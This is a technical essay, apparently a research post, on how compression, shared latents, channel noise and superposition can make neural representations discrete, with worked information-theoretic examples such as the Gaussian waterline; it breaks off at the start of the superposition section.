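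Compression can recover groups that do not appear as separate peaks in the data. Take two Gaussian groups with variance 1 and centres at −0.8 and 0.8. They overlap so much that the combined density has a single peak at 0. At an error budget of 1, the best reproduction still consists of two points, at −0.8 and 0.8. Martínez notes that, for overlapping Gaussians of this kind in general, the largest optimal set of signals has one signal for each Gaussian.

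His second example has nine yes-or-no features, such as whether an animal has wings. Each feature matches the same hidden cause 95% of the time. Storing all nine exactly takes about 3.6 bits on average, but a single bit recording whether most of the features are present reduces the share of wrong features from 50% to 5%. The receiver decodes that bit as "all present" or "all absent".

Martínez applies the same approach to exemplars. In experiments by Smith and Minda (1998), people's behaviour changed as they practised a categorisation task, and some psychologists concluded that they had switched from prototypes to exemplars. Martínez thinks a simpler explanation is that the best set of categories changes as the rate increases. His argument shows what an efficient system would do, but not that people or neural networks minimise this particular quantity.

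### A circle that stays whole

The theorems of Fix and Rose apply to a single number. Representations have many dimensions, and there compression can leave a continuous shape intact.

Let x be uniform on a circle of radius 1, as the time of year might be, and let q be a reproduction that minimizes the objective −E[ln Z(x)]. Rotating q by any angle leaves the objective unchanged, because the source is unchanged by rotation. Averaging q over all rotations spreads each of its points into a ring. Since Z(x) is an average over q, it becomes the average of its values for the rotated versions. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the objective cannot increase, and the averaged reproduction is also optimal.

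The two averages are equal only if Z(x) is the same all the way around the circle, but with a finite set of points away from the centre, Z(x) always varies at least slightly. *A Block Hierarchy for Rate-Distortion and Dispersion of Binary Markov Sources* (2026) uses the same strictness of the logarithm to show that the best reproduction of binary words is unique. Below β = 1, the best reproduction of the circle is the single point at its centre. Above β = 1, it is a ring, and every finite set of points does worse. At β = 2, the ring has a radius of about 0.83.

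Two dimensions differ from one because a smooth function on a plane can equal 1 along a curve without equalling 1 everywhere. The argument also works for a blurred ring or a filled disc, since it requires only that the source be unchanged by rotation. Martínez states Rose's theorem without restricting it to one dimension, and these cases show that the restriction is necessary.

The best reproduction can be a complete ring even when the data are spread unevenly around the circle. Suppose the density at angle θ is proportional to 1 + ε cos θ, which makes one side more common than the other. At β = 2, as long as ε is below 0.83, the best reproduction is a complete ring with density proportional to 1 + (ε/0.83) cos θ. For larger ε, this formula would give negative densities, so the best reproduction would have to take a different form.

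However, a ring compresses only slightly better than enough evenly spaced points. At β = 2, seven such points score only about two millionths of a nat worse than the full ring. The pressure to compress is therefore unlikely to explain why a network represents a cyclic quantity with a smooth ring or with a few separate points.

### Keeping only what predicts the label

Squared error treats all differences in x alike. In practice, some differences matter more. The information bottleneck measures accuracy by how much the summary reveals about something else, such as a label. In the description by Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, it looks for a latent U that maximises

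I(U;L) − γ I(U;X)

where X is the input, L is the label and γ is the price of information. (They write β for this price, which is the reverse of its role above.)

Suppose the labels are "dog" and "wolf". Two photographs that are equally likely to show a wolf can share one value of U with no loss of information about the label, however different they look. The bottleneck therefore discards the camera angle before anything that helps tell the animals apart. If each photograph determines its label, the smallest summary that preserves all the information about the label has two values. When the photographs vary smoothly within each class, those two points come from the labels.

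A hard-clustering variant replaces the rate I(U;X) with H(U), the entropy of the summary. The two are related by

I(U;X) = H(U) − H(U|X)

The last term is the randomness in how the encoder assigns an input. The ordinary bottleneck does not penalize this randomness, so it often uses soft assignments. The variant does penalize it, and its best encoder sends each input to a single cluster. But a continuous latent has infinite entropy, so choosing this objective already commits us to a discrete summary. It would split even the evenly populated circle into arcs. A limit on the number of estimates, such as a short list of colour words, would do the same, and on a perfectly even circle the borders between the arcs could go anywhere.

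### Networks trained at different rates

The theory describes the best possible codes, but trained networks may not learn them. A direct way to check is to train the same network several times with different limits on how much information it can encode.

D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) did this with a β-VAE in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*. This network encodes each image as a probability distribution over a latent space, then reconstructs the image from a sample of that distribution. Its training loss combines the reconstruction error with an estimate of the rate, which measures how far the encoded distribution is from a fixed one. They trained networks on 50,000 images of 1 to 50 black squares, at 14 target rates from 50 to 5,000 nats.

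At 5,000 nats, the main direction of variation in the latent space formed a "number line", along which the number of squares changed gradually. A simple linear readout of the number was off by 1.7 squares on average. At 50 nats, the average error was 5.1, and the readout tended to underestimate large numbers. Compression had shrunk the latent space about tenfold along its main directions, but the number line remained and had not visibly broken into points. The result was similar in networks that also learned to report the number of squares.

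This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that compression produces points, because the networks had little need to compress number itself. Recording a number between 1 and 50 exactly takes at most ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. Even the most restricted network had twelve times that capacity, although it also had to store the positions and sizes of the squares. The design also favours smooth codes, because a β-VAE adds noise to every representation and usually pulls them all towards one bell curve. Finally, a gradual change along the main direction does not rule out small gaps.

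In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues varied compression in a network that could only use discrete codes. Its encoder replaces each input's representation with a nearby entry from a learned list of prototypes. The researchers first trained the network to recognise ten kinds of clothing in small photographs, usually with about 90% accuracy. They then gradually raised a penalty on the entropy of the choice among prototypes until the network did no better than chance.

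With a weak penalty, the network used many prototypes, including two for different types of handbag. As the penalty grew, prototypes merged, starting with those for similar items, much as the theory would suggest. At one stage, T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses shared a single prototype. Moderate compression also worked best for learning a new task from very few examples. With one labelled example each of tops, shoes and other items, the network's accuracy peaked at roughly 70%, compared with 40% for a β-VAE.

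This is good evidence that compression can control how many concepts a network keeps. But the researchers built in the discreteness, so the experiment cannot show that compression creates separate concepts in a network that is free to use a continuum. The two experiments gave different results largely because each design favours a different type of code.

### Does ordinary training compress?

Most networks have no rate term in their training objective. For them, the theory is relevant only if something else makes information costly.

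In a network without noise, nothing directly limits how precisely a continuous representation can distinguish inputs. Each input produces exactly one representation, and Sefidgaran and colleagues point out that the rate I(U;X) can then be very large or even infinite. Reversible transformations of the representation don't change this rate. If a network gathers its representations into tight clusters but keeps tiny differences within each cluster, it has discarded no information by this measure, even though the representations look compressed.

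Finite precision sets a very loose limit on how much information a layer can hold. A layer with 896 activations, each stored as a 16-bit number, can hold up to 14,336 bits, while choosing one token from 256,000 takes only 18 bits. The layer has to carry more than the next token, and interference between features that share neurons reduces its usable capacity. Even so, it is probably not as short of capacity as the two-point code above, which carries about half a bit.

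Adding noise would make the rate finite, and clustering would then measurably lower it. Suppose an activation is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noisy value keeps about 1.7 nats of information about the original. If the activations gather at −1 and 1 instead, it keeps about 0.7 nats. A noisy network that forms clusters is therefore compressing, but we can't conclude from this that a pressure to compress caused the clusters. The training objective might reward clusters for another reason, with the lower rate as a side effect.

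Compression may also help networks generalise, or do well on new data. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data, and this bound is tighter when the latents have a short joint description. They also cite experiments in which the gap depended on "geometrical compression", where latents concentrate around a few clusters, rather than on I(U;X). These findings could explain why clustered networks perform well, and perhaps why researchers choose them. But training responds only to the training data, so a benefit on new data cannot influence it.

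Stage-like learning from small initial weights temporarily limits how many directions a network uses, but a single direction can still hold a continuous quantity with unlimited precision.

The effect of model size is also hard to explain by scarce capacity. Janiak and colleagues found sharper steps in larger models, which have more capacity and so should need crude codes less. Steps are not clusters, so this doesn't refute the scarce-capacity account, but it suggests that some of the discreteness people observe in language models has a different cause.

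## How an error budget sets the number of components

In the last section, each summary described one source to one receiver. Many concepts must also explain why separate observations agree. People who look at a dog from different sides see different things, but the dog's presence explains much of what their views have in common. A recent theory of such shared concepts predicts that they lose components one at a time.

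### Two cameras in one room

Alice and Bob watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. Alice's feed is X₁ and Bob's is X₂. The feeds differ, but each helps predict the other because both show the same dog on the same rug. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell ask what conditions a latent Λ must satisfy to capture what the feeds share.

They want Λ to explain all the dependence between the feeds, so that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one feed from the other. The mediation error measures how far Λ falls short of this:

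mediation error = I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

This is the information, measured here in bits, that the feeds still share once Λ is known. They also want Alice and Bob each to be able to work out Λ from one feed alone. They measure the shortfall by H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one feed. If all these errors are zero, Λ is an exact natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one chunk from a distant one.

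The entropy of a continuous latent is infinite, so a 2026 series of posts on Gaussian natural latents uses a more lenient measure:

redundancy errors = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂)

The first is what Bob's feed would add to Alice's knowledge of Λ, and the second is what hers would add to his.

Wentworth and Lorell care about these conditions because the conditions guarantee translation between minds. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain the same dependence. No other kind of latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could, for example, use one of the raw feeds as his latent, so Alice's concept must be computable from each feed.

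### Why a little noise rules out an exact answer

In 1973 Gács and Körner studied what is now called the common part, the most informative variable that two people can each compute with certainty from their own observations. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two systems that label traffic at a junction. One uses the label "car" where the other uses "sedan" or "SUV". Both can always identify a "light vehicle", but only the second can tell a sedan from an SUV.

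A little noise can eliminate the common part. Suppose Alice sees a fair coin flip, X₁, and Bob sees a copy of it, X₂. The common part is the flip itself, which carries 1 bit. Now suppose a fresh flip replaces Bob's copy 1% of the time. When Alice sees heads, Bob may see heads or tails, so he has to compute the same answer from both values to be sure of matching hers. An answer that never varies carries no information, so the common part drops from 1 bit to 0, even though the two flips still have 0.955 bits of mutual information.

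For Gaussian feeds, no exact solution exists at any level of noise. Karakasis and Saad cite Witsenhausen's result that, under mild conditions, two variables have a common part only if some function of one correlates perfectly with some function of the other. If two Gaussian variables have correlation ρ, no function of one can correlate with a function of the other more strongly than |ρ|. The common part is therefore empty unless |ρ| = 1, when each variable determines the other.

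Approximate solutions can exist when exact ones do not. In the noisy coin example, let Λ be Alice's flip. It explains all the dependence, and Bob has only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. But small changes to a distribution sometimes have large effects. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which two agents' latents differ by roughly a million bits in how much they reveal about the data, even though the agents agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the latent implies.

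### What a full explanation costs

Wyner approached the problem from the other side in 1975. He looked for the smallest latent with zero mediation error, where size means the information I(X₁,X₂;Λ) that the latent carries about the two observations together. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, give its size for two Gaussian variables as

C = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

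An exact explanation has to contain more information than the observations share. At ρ = 0.9, it needs 2.12 bits, although the observations share only 1.20 bits.

Alice and Bob cannot each recover the extra information from their own feed. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(Λ;X₂)

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ) − I(X₁;X₂)

Adding these gives what the series calls the sum rule:

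sum of the redundancy errors = size of Λ − I(X₁;X₂) + mediation error

Sula and Gastpar use the same identity in one of their proofs, and it holds for any distribution. For Gaussian feeds with zero mediation error, the right-hand side is at least log₂(1 + ρ), so the larger redundancy error is at least half of that. This lower bound is 0.46 bits at ρ = 0.9 and approaches half a bit as the feeds become nearly identical. If the feeds are exactly identical, the redundancy error can be zero, because Λ can be the feed itself.

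A biased coin shows where the half-bit comes from. Suppose Alice and Bob each see 1,000 flips of the same coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The bias explains everything the two batches have in common, but Bob's flips would still double Alice's sample and halve the variance of her estimate of the bias. Halving the variance reduces her uncertainty by ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, however many flips she has already seen.

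A cruder concept is easier to share. Wentworth and Lorell consider the median of a batch, which records whether most of the flips were heads. If Λ is the median of Alice's batch, Bob's uncertainty about it is only about 0.06 bits. But the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 bit of that.

The series works out this trade-off for a single pair of Gaussian variables. Suppose we allow a mediation error of δ, and let α be the correlation that remains between the feeds once we know Λ, so that δ = −½ log₂(1 − α²). Each redundancy error can then be as low as

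½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + α))

At ρ = 0.9, leaving 0.08 bits unexplained lowers the redundancy errors from 0.46 to 0.26 bits. The best balance is about 0.18 bits for each of the three errors.

Shared concepts describe clustered data with much less error. Suppose the room contains either a dog or a wolf, with equal probability. Each feed gives one number, 3 for a wolf or −3 for a dog, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the feeds is again 0.9. This time the kind of animal explains all the dependence between them, and either feed alone leaves less than 0.006 bits of uncertainty about which animal it is.

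The series suggests that the difficulty of sharing a continuous concept may be part of the reason why minds and other systems use discrete schemes, such as symbolic language and the genetic code. The dog and wolf example fits this idea, but only because the animals come in two kinds. Suppose instead that the feeds are Gaussian with the same correlation, and Alice divides her feed into "above average" and "below average". Bob then has 0.45 bits of uncertainty about her category, and the category leaves about 0.65 bits of the dependence between the feeds unexplained. Both errors are far larger than the 0.18 bits that a continuous latent achieves. Wanting to share concepts is therefore a reason to use existing clusters, but not to divide a continuum into two categories.

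### The waterline

Alice's and Bob's feeds have many features in common, and some overlap more than others. Canonical correlation analysis, which the statistician Hotelling introduced in 1936, separates these features. It finds a weighted sum of Alice's measurements and a weighted sum of Bob's that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds the next most correlated pair that is independent of the first, and so on. For Gaussian feeds, the result is a set of independent pairs with correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and each pair is one component of what the feeds share.

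Suppose there are three components, which track the dog's position (ρ = 0.9), size (0.6) and colour (0.3). We want the smallest latent whose total mediation error is at most δ, so we have to decide how much error to allow in each component.

If a component's leftover correlation is r, allowing a little more error there makes the latent smaller by 1/r bits for each bit of error. This reduction is largest where r is smallest, so we should always allow further error in the component with the least leftover correlation. All three leftovers therefore rise together from zero. When they reach 0.3, the latent no longer explains any of the correlation in colour, so that component's leftover can't rise further. The other two continue to rise together until they reach 0.6.

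The common level r is the waterline. Components with correlations above r stay in the latent, and those below it drop out. The budget fixes r through

Σᵢ −½ log₂(1 − min(ρᵢ, r)²) = δ

where each term is the information that one component leaves unexplained. The author of the series announced this result ahead of a promised post about it, and gave the formula in a comment. The main theorem was already in print. Sula and Gastpar had proved in 2019 that the best allocation has this form, and that no latent of any other shape can beat a Gaussian one.

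In the example, the dependence in position, size and colour is 1.20, 0.32 and 0.07 bits. The latent drops colour when each of the three components leaves 0.068 bits unexplained, at a total budget of 3 × 0.068, or about 0.20 bits. It drops size at 0.068 + 2 × 0.322, or about 0.71 bits. It drops position at about 1.59 bits, when the budget equals the total dependence and the latent can be empty.

The last three columns of the table give the number of bits of information that the latent keeps about each component. This is ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) minus the same expression with r in place of ρ, or zero if the component lies below the waterline.

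| Mediation error allowed | Waterline r | Position (0.9) | Size (0.6) | Colour (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.31 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.59 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Components fade before they disappear

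The series predicts that as observers move apart and their correlations weaken, their shared concepts will lose components rather than blur. The mathematics supports the loss of components better than it supports the absence of blurring.

Components disappear one at a time, as long as no two correlations are equal, but each shrinks gradually first. The information about colour falls from 0.45 bits to 0.14 and then to 0.005 before it reaches zero. At the threshold where the count drops from three to two, the latent hardly changes. Its total size and the rate at which it shrinks both change continuously there.

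The surviving components also carry less information. Suppose the budget stays at 0.10 bits, and moving the cameras apart multiplies all three correlations by the same factor s. Colour drops out when s falls to 0.71, size at 0.41 and position at 0.33. By the time colour drops out, the information about position has already fallen from 1.81 bits to 0.78. The shared concept blurs, but unlike in ordinary blurring, its weak components reach exactly zero while the strong ones remain.

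The steps are clear only when there are a few components with well-separated correlations. If two feeds shared several hundred features with closely spaced correlations, losing one feature would make little difference, and the count would appear to decline smoothly. The theory doesn't explain where the error budget comes from. With a budget of zero, the latent would keep every component, however weak.

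An error budget can explain why a concept has a definite number of components, but not why its examples would form clusters. The best latent is Gaussian whether it has three components or one, so its density has a single peak, much as a bell curve stays a bell curve when we compress it under squared error. Strictly speaking, the theory does not determine the number of peaks, because mutual information stays the same if we reversibly relabel the values of Λ. Some relabellings would concentrate the values in two places, but nothing in the theory favours them.

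### The same steps for a single observer

The waterline applies to a latent that can draw on both feeds, but a network usually receives only one. The information bottleneck fits that situation better. It weighs how much a latent reveals about a relevant variable against how much it keeps about the input. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, study the case where all the variables are Gaussian. With little capacity, the best code is a single number, a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Beyond a certain capacity, a second component appears, and at a higher capacity, a third.

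The components appear one at a time because each has diminishing returns. Suppose Alice's network encodes her feed to predict Bob's. Encoding a component initially provides ρ² bits about Bob's feed per bit used, which is 0.81 for position, 0.36 for size and 0.09 for colour. The network should therefore encode only position at first. As it encodes position more accurately, the return falls, reaching 0.36 after 1.46 bits. From then on, size is an equally good use of capacity. The network should start encoding colour once it has used 3.97 bits in total.

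These are the waterline's steps in reverse. If Λ depends only on Alice's feed (and on noise unrelated to Bob's), then

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂) − I(Λ;X₂)

so limiting the mediation error is the same as requiring Λ to reveal a certain amount about Bob's feed. The bottleneck finds the cheapest way to do that. At any point, the return on a component equals the square of its leftover correlation, so the optimal code again leaves all the surviving components with the same leftover correlation r. The network therefore keeps three, two or one components at exactly the same mediation budgets as before.

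At the point where colour drops out, a latent that draws on both feeds carries about 2.2 bits, while one that uses only Alice's feed carries about 4.0, because it has to encode some of her camera's noise along with the dog. The steps are as gradual as before, since each new component starts with no information and grows from there.

### Does the space of concepts have gaps?

One commenter used image compression to argue against Wentworth's view that there are gaps between natural concepts. Suppose someone has to send a 256-by-256-pixel picture of a dog using only 100 colours, and wants to minimise the squared error. The best palette will be slightly different if the error is measured in hue, saturation and lightness instead of red, green and blue. The palette will also shift if the dog is slightly different or stands at another angle, or if a cruder algorithm picks the colours. The commenter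 expects concepts to shift in the same way with a system's values, training data and senses.

The reply in that discussion stressed the words "slightly different". Different clustering algorithms will place clusters in slightly different positions on the same scatter of points. But one algorithm may find six clusters and another only two, and no series of intermediate answers connects those results. On this view, the palettes are versions of one concept, like the slightly different borders of "dog".

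This reply works less well for the Gaussian theory. We can turn a latent with three components into one with two by gradually fading out the third. If the latents along the way count as different concepts from the two-component one, some concepts are arbitrarily close to it.

The directions of the components can also vary smoothly. Galstyan and colleagues apply their analysis to a mass on a spring that random forces keep in motion. An observer encodes the mass's current position and velocity to predict their future values. When capacity is low, the best code keeps a single mixture of position and velocity. That mixture depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict, so two observers who predict slightly different distances ahead will generally use slightly different mixtures.

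In the gear example, the natural abstractions hypothesis predicts that hardly any systems will track mixtures, but an efficient observer of the spring would track one. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that an observer with enough capacity keeps both components, and that two observers that both keep position and velocity can translate between their concepts exactly. This answer is reasonable when capacity is plentiful, but the theory of dropped components is about observers with limited capacity.

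### How to test for a waterline

A test needs data whose correlations are known in advance. Researchers could generate three hidden pairs of Gaussian variables with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. They could render one variable from each pair into the first camera's image and the other into the second camera's image. A network would take only the first image as input and learn to predict the second through a noisy layer. The researchers would train many copies, each with a different amount of noise or a different penalty on information, and measure the correlation that remains within each hidden pair given the layer's activations.

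If the total mediation error in one of the networks is 0.50 bits, the waterline predicts leftover correlations of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.30. The two strongest components have equal leftover correlations, and the weakest component's correlation is unchanged. If the network instead left the same fraction of each component's dependence unexplained, the leftover correlations would be about 0.64, 0.36 and 0.17.

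Equal leftover correlation in the surviving components is much better evidence for the waterline than a fall in the number of components. Saxe and colleagues showed with a linear network that strong components can be learned first, so a network that stopped training early would also lack the weak ones. A layer with too few neurons could have the same effect. But in both cases the network could learn the strong components almost perfectly, which would leave little correlation in them.

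Karakasis and Saad warn that sufficiently flexible networks can find functions of two views that agree on the training examples even when the views share no information that would explain the agreement. Researchers would therefore also have to measure the leftover correlations on images not used in training.

A positive result in this set-up would show that training can find the optimal code when noise and a suitable objective impose the trade-off. To learn whether ordinary networks do the same, researchers would need to look for the pattern in networks trained only to predict, without the information penalty or added noise. The pattern would be harder to measure there because a layer without noise can preserve a component in tiny differences, so researchers would have to decide how small a difference later layers can use.

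## Why noise and interference favour separated codes

In the last two sections, errors arose because a summary left something out. Random noise, or interference from other features that share the same neurons, can also damage a good representation after the network has computed it. Later layers then cannot tell nearly equal values apart, so the network has a reason to use values that are far apart.

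### Sending a number through noise

Suppose one layer can set an activation X anywhere between −A and A, and the next layer receives Y = X + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. We want the distribution of X that maximises the mutual information I(X;Y), so that Y carries as much information about X as possible. In the compression problem, the data fixed the distribution of x and we penalised each nat of information. Here we choose how often to use each value of X, and the noise limits the information.

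Smith showed in 1971 that the best distribution uses only finitely many values, or levels, even though the whole range is available. The proof relies on a test function much like c(y) in compression:

i(x) = ∫ p(y|x) ln(p(y|x) / p(y)) dy

The quantity i(x) measures how much the outputs that x produces differ from the outputs overall. In *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel*, Dytso, Yagli and colleagues (2019) state that a distribution is optimal exactly when i(x) equals C at every level in use and is no higher anywhere else in the range. C is then the capacity, the largest possible I(X;Y). If i(x) were higher at some unused level, using that level occasionally would convey more information.

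Suppose the layer uses only −A and A, equally often. Then

i(x) = (x² + A²)/2 − E[ln cosh(A(x + Z))]

and we can check whether a level at 0 would help.

| A | i(x) at −A and A (nats) | i(x) at 0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 1.665 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

Sharma and Shamai found that two levels are best up to A ≈ 1.665. Beyond that, a third level appears at 0. They calculated that three levels are enough up to A ≈ 2.786, but this relied on a conjecture that levels appear one at a time.

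The number of levels is always finite because i(x), like c(y), can be constant throughout an interval only if it is constant everywhere. If it were, the output density p(y) would have to be the same for every real y, which is impossible for a probability distribution.

Separate levels have a large advantage only when there is a lot of noise. At A = 1, spreading X evenly over the range conveys at most 0.14 nats, less than half of what two levels convey. At A = 100, the capacity is about 3.9 nats, and bounds in *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support of the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN* (Wang, Barletta and Dytso, 2025) show that an even spread comes within about 0.02 nats of it.

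The levels also become harder to tell apart as the range grows. Wang and colleagues proved that the number of levels grows at least as fast as A√(ln A), which is faster than the growth in proportion to A that Dytso and colleagues had conjectured. The average gap between levels therefore shrinks towards zero, though very slowly. The true growth rate is still unknown, but *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems* (Abbott and Machta, 2017) gives a heuristic argument that the number grows as A^(4/3).

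Even if a layer uses two exact levels, noise can merge them before they reach the next layer. The sum of two equal bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 has two peaks only if their centres are more than 2 apart. When A is below 1, the best input has two separate values, but the noisy output forms a single hump. A researcher would therefore see two clusters in activations measured before the noise is added, but not in those measured afterwards.

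### The limit matters as well as the noise

Without a limit on X, the layer could make its activations so large that the noise hardly mattered. Smith's limit applies to every value. If we instead limit the average of X² to P, X can occasionally be large, and the best input distribution is a continuous bell curve.

The reason is that I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Z), where h is differential entropy. The noise fixes h(Z), so the best input maximises h(Y). Xie notes in lecture slides on information theory that a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. If X is Gaussian, so is Y, and the capacity is ½ ln(1 + P). The same noise can therefore favour two points or a smooth continuum, depending on how the input is limited.

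Dytso and colleagues show that the best input is again a finite set of levels when both limits apply. This result depends on Gaussian noise. Stapmanns, Eilers and colleagues (2025) studied uniform noise in *Phase Transitions of the Additive Uniform Noise Channel with Peak Amplitude*. Suppose X lies between 0 and 1 and the noise shifts it by up to 1/8 in either direction. The levels 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 then produce ranges of output that sit side by side without overlapping, and using these five levels equally often is optimal.

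The group then limited the average value of an increasing function of X. If the function is linear or concave, the best input stays discrete. If it is strictly convex, as X² is, and the limit is tight enough to matter, the best input covers the whole range.

Their proof for convex costs is by contradiction. With a cost limit, the test compares i(x) with a constant plus a multiple of the cost, and the two must be equal at every level in use. Suppose the best input left a gap between two levels, and draw a straight line between the shared values at those levels. Inside the gap, i(x) would lie on or above this line, while the constant plus the multiple of a convex cost would lie below it. Using some value inside the gap would then improve on the best input, which is a contradiction.

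In more than one dimension, the shape of the limit also matters. If the limit applies to the length of the activation vector, and the noise is equally strong in every direction, the best inputs lie on a finite number of concentric shells, which in two dimensions are continuous rings. But if each neuron has its own limit and independent noise, it is best to treat each neuron as a separate channel. Two neurons with A = 1 would then use the four corners of a square. Noise could therefore favour clusters in a layer of sigmoid units, each of which has a limited range, and continuous shells in a layer that limits only the length of its activation vector.

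### Learning from a few coin flips

The same mathematics applies to learning from limited data, with an experiment in place of the channel. In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) look for the prior that maximizes the information gained from an experiment. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity before any data are collected.

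Suppose the unknown is a coin's probability θ of landing heads, and we can flip it only once. The information we expect to gain is the entropy of the flip minus the average entropy that remains once we know θ. A coin that always lands the same way has no remaining entropy, so the prior that maximizes this information puts half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. The flip then gives us one bit, compared with 0.28 bits under a uniform prior.

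With more flips, the best prior adds values between 0 and 1, and it approaches a smooth distribution as the number of flips grows. A measurement with Gaussian error follows a similar pattern. If the unknown lies between 0 and 1 and the error has standard deviation 0.1, the best prior has five values.

When there are several unknowns, limited data can also reduce the number of components. The group imagined measuring the remaining activity of a sample with equal amounts of two radioactive isotopes at two times. If the measurements are very noisy, the best prior allows only two cases: neither isotope decays, or both decay instantly. With better measurements, it adds cases where the isotopes decay at the same rate, so one number describes both. It includes cases with different rates only when the measurements are even more precise.

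Exact continuous symmetry is an exception. If the unknown is a position on a circle and the error is the same everywhere, the best prior is uniform. So limited data, like compression, need not split a cyclic quantity into discrete points.

These priors describe which values an experiment could usefully distinguish, not how often the values occur. Abbott and Machta acknowledge that a prior excluding almost every value would be a very strange statement of belief. A network that predicts coin flips has to fit the coins in its data, even if most are nearly fair. The result supports discrete concepts only if something rewards the network for making its internal values easy to recover from noisy evidence.

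### Adding noise to a code layer

Semantic hashing, a method for finding similar documents, deliberately uses noise to do this. In one version, a network compresses the counts of 2,000 common words into a code of about 30 numbers and is trained to reconstruct the counts from that code. The aim is to give each document a binary code, with similar codes for similar documents.

The code units are sigmoids, and without noise the network can use the middle of their range to store fine distinctions. To prevent this, the developers added Gaussian noise to the total input of each code unit during the last stage of training. They kept the noise fixed for each document so that training remained deterministic.

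A sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero, so noise in its input hardly changes its output there. The network can therefore protect its code by making the inputs strongly positive or negative, which pushes the outputs towards 1 or 0.

The activations became bimodal, and the developers could round them to 0 or 1. In a version with 128 code units, trained on newsgroup posts, they set the threshold at 0.1, which suggests that the "off" values lay very close to 0. They compared the activations before and after the last stage of training, but this stage also taught the network to reconstruct documents better, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. A copy trained in the same way without noise would have been a better control.

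Still, this is a fairly direct example of noise and a limited range producing separate peaks. Most networks do not have such strong noise in a narrow code layer, so the example shows what noise can do but does not explain why ordinary networks form concepts.

### Messages that cluster without noise

Clusters can also form in a noiseless communication channel. For example, in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) trained two small networks, a sender and a receiver, to play a game about objects with five numerical properties, such as size and darkness.

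In each round, the sender saw a set of objects and one of ten rules, such as "the largest" or "the least dark". It sent two numbers to the receiver, which had to produce the object that the rule picked out. The design did not require the messages to be discrete.

The researchers trained 20 pairs of networks on each of eight versions of the game. The receiver saw either the sender's objects in a different order or a completely different set. In both cases, the networks played with either "strict" sets of ten, where each object fitted exactly one rule, or sets of 5, 10 or 15, where an object could fit several rules or none.

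Before training, the networks chose the right object from a set of ten about 10% of the time, as they would by guessing. After training, accuracy ranged from about 28% to 64%, depending on the version. The messages also formed clusters, mostly one for each rule. To measure this, the researchers ran a clustering algorithm on messages from 100 sets of objects, labelled each cluster with its most common rule, and scored how well the labels matched the real rules. The average score was at least 0.90 out of 1 in seven versions and 0.54 in the eighth, where the receiver saw a different set of five objects.

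The researchers also gave the receiver artificial messages, each the average of ten real ones from the same cluster. In most versions, the receiver did about as well with these as with real messages. When the researchers moved a message gradually from one cluster to another, the receiver's accuracy changed fairly sharply in between, so the messages showed steps as well as clusters.

The messages reached the receiver unchanged, so these clusters are not evidence for the effect of noise. The most likely cause is that the sender received the ten rules as separate inputs. When the receiver saw a different set of objects, the rule was the only useful thing the sender could communicate. When both saw the same objects, the sender could have described the target object's properties, which vary continuously, but its messages still clustered by rule. Limited capacity may have contributed, because two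 numbers cannot easily describe five properties.

A stronger test would give the sender a continuous range of rules, such as "the object with the highest value of a × size + b × darkness", with a and b free to vary. If the messages still formed clusters, the ten rules could not be causing them. The researchers could then add noise to the channel and see whether the clusters moved further apart.

### When features share neurons

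A trained network usually runs without added noise, but its features can interfere with one another. This happens in superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so an active feature also shows up faintly as several others.

Elhage and colleagues introduced a simple model of the problem in 2022. The input x is a list of feature values, most of which are zero at any one time. A matrix W compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx, and the same matrix, transposed, produces the reconstruction:

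output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

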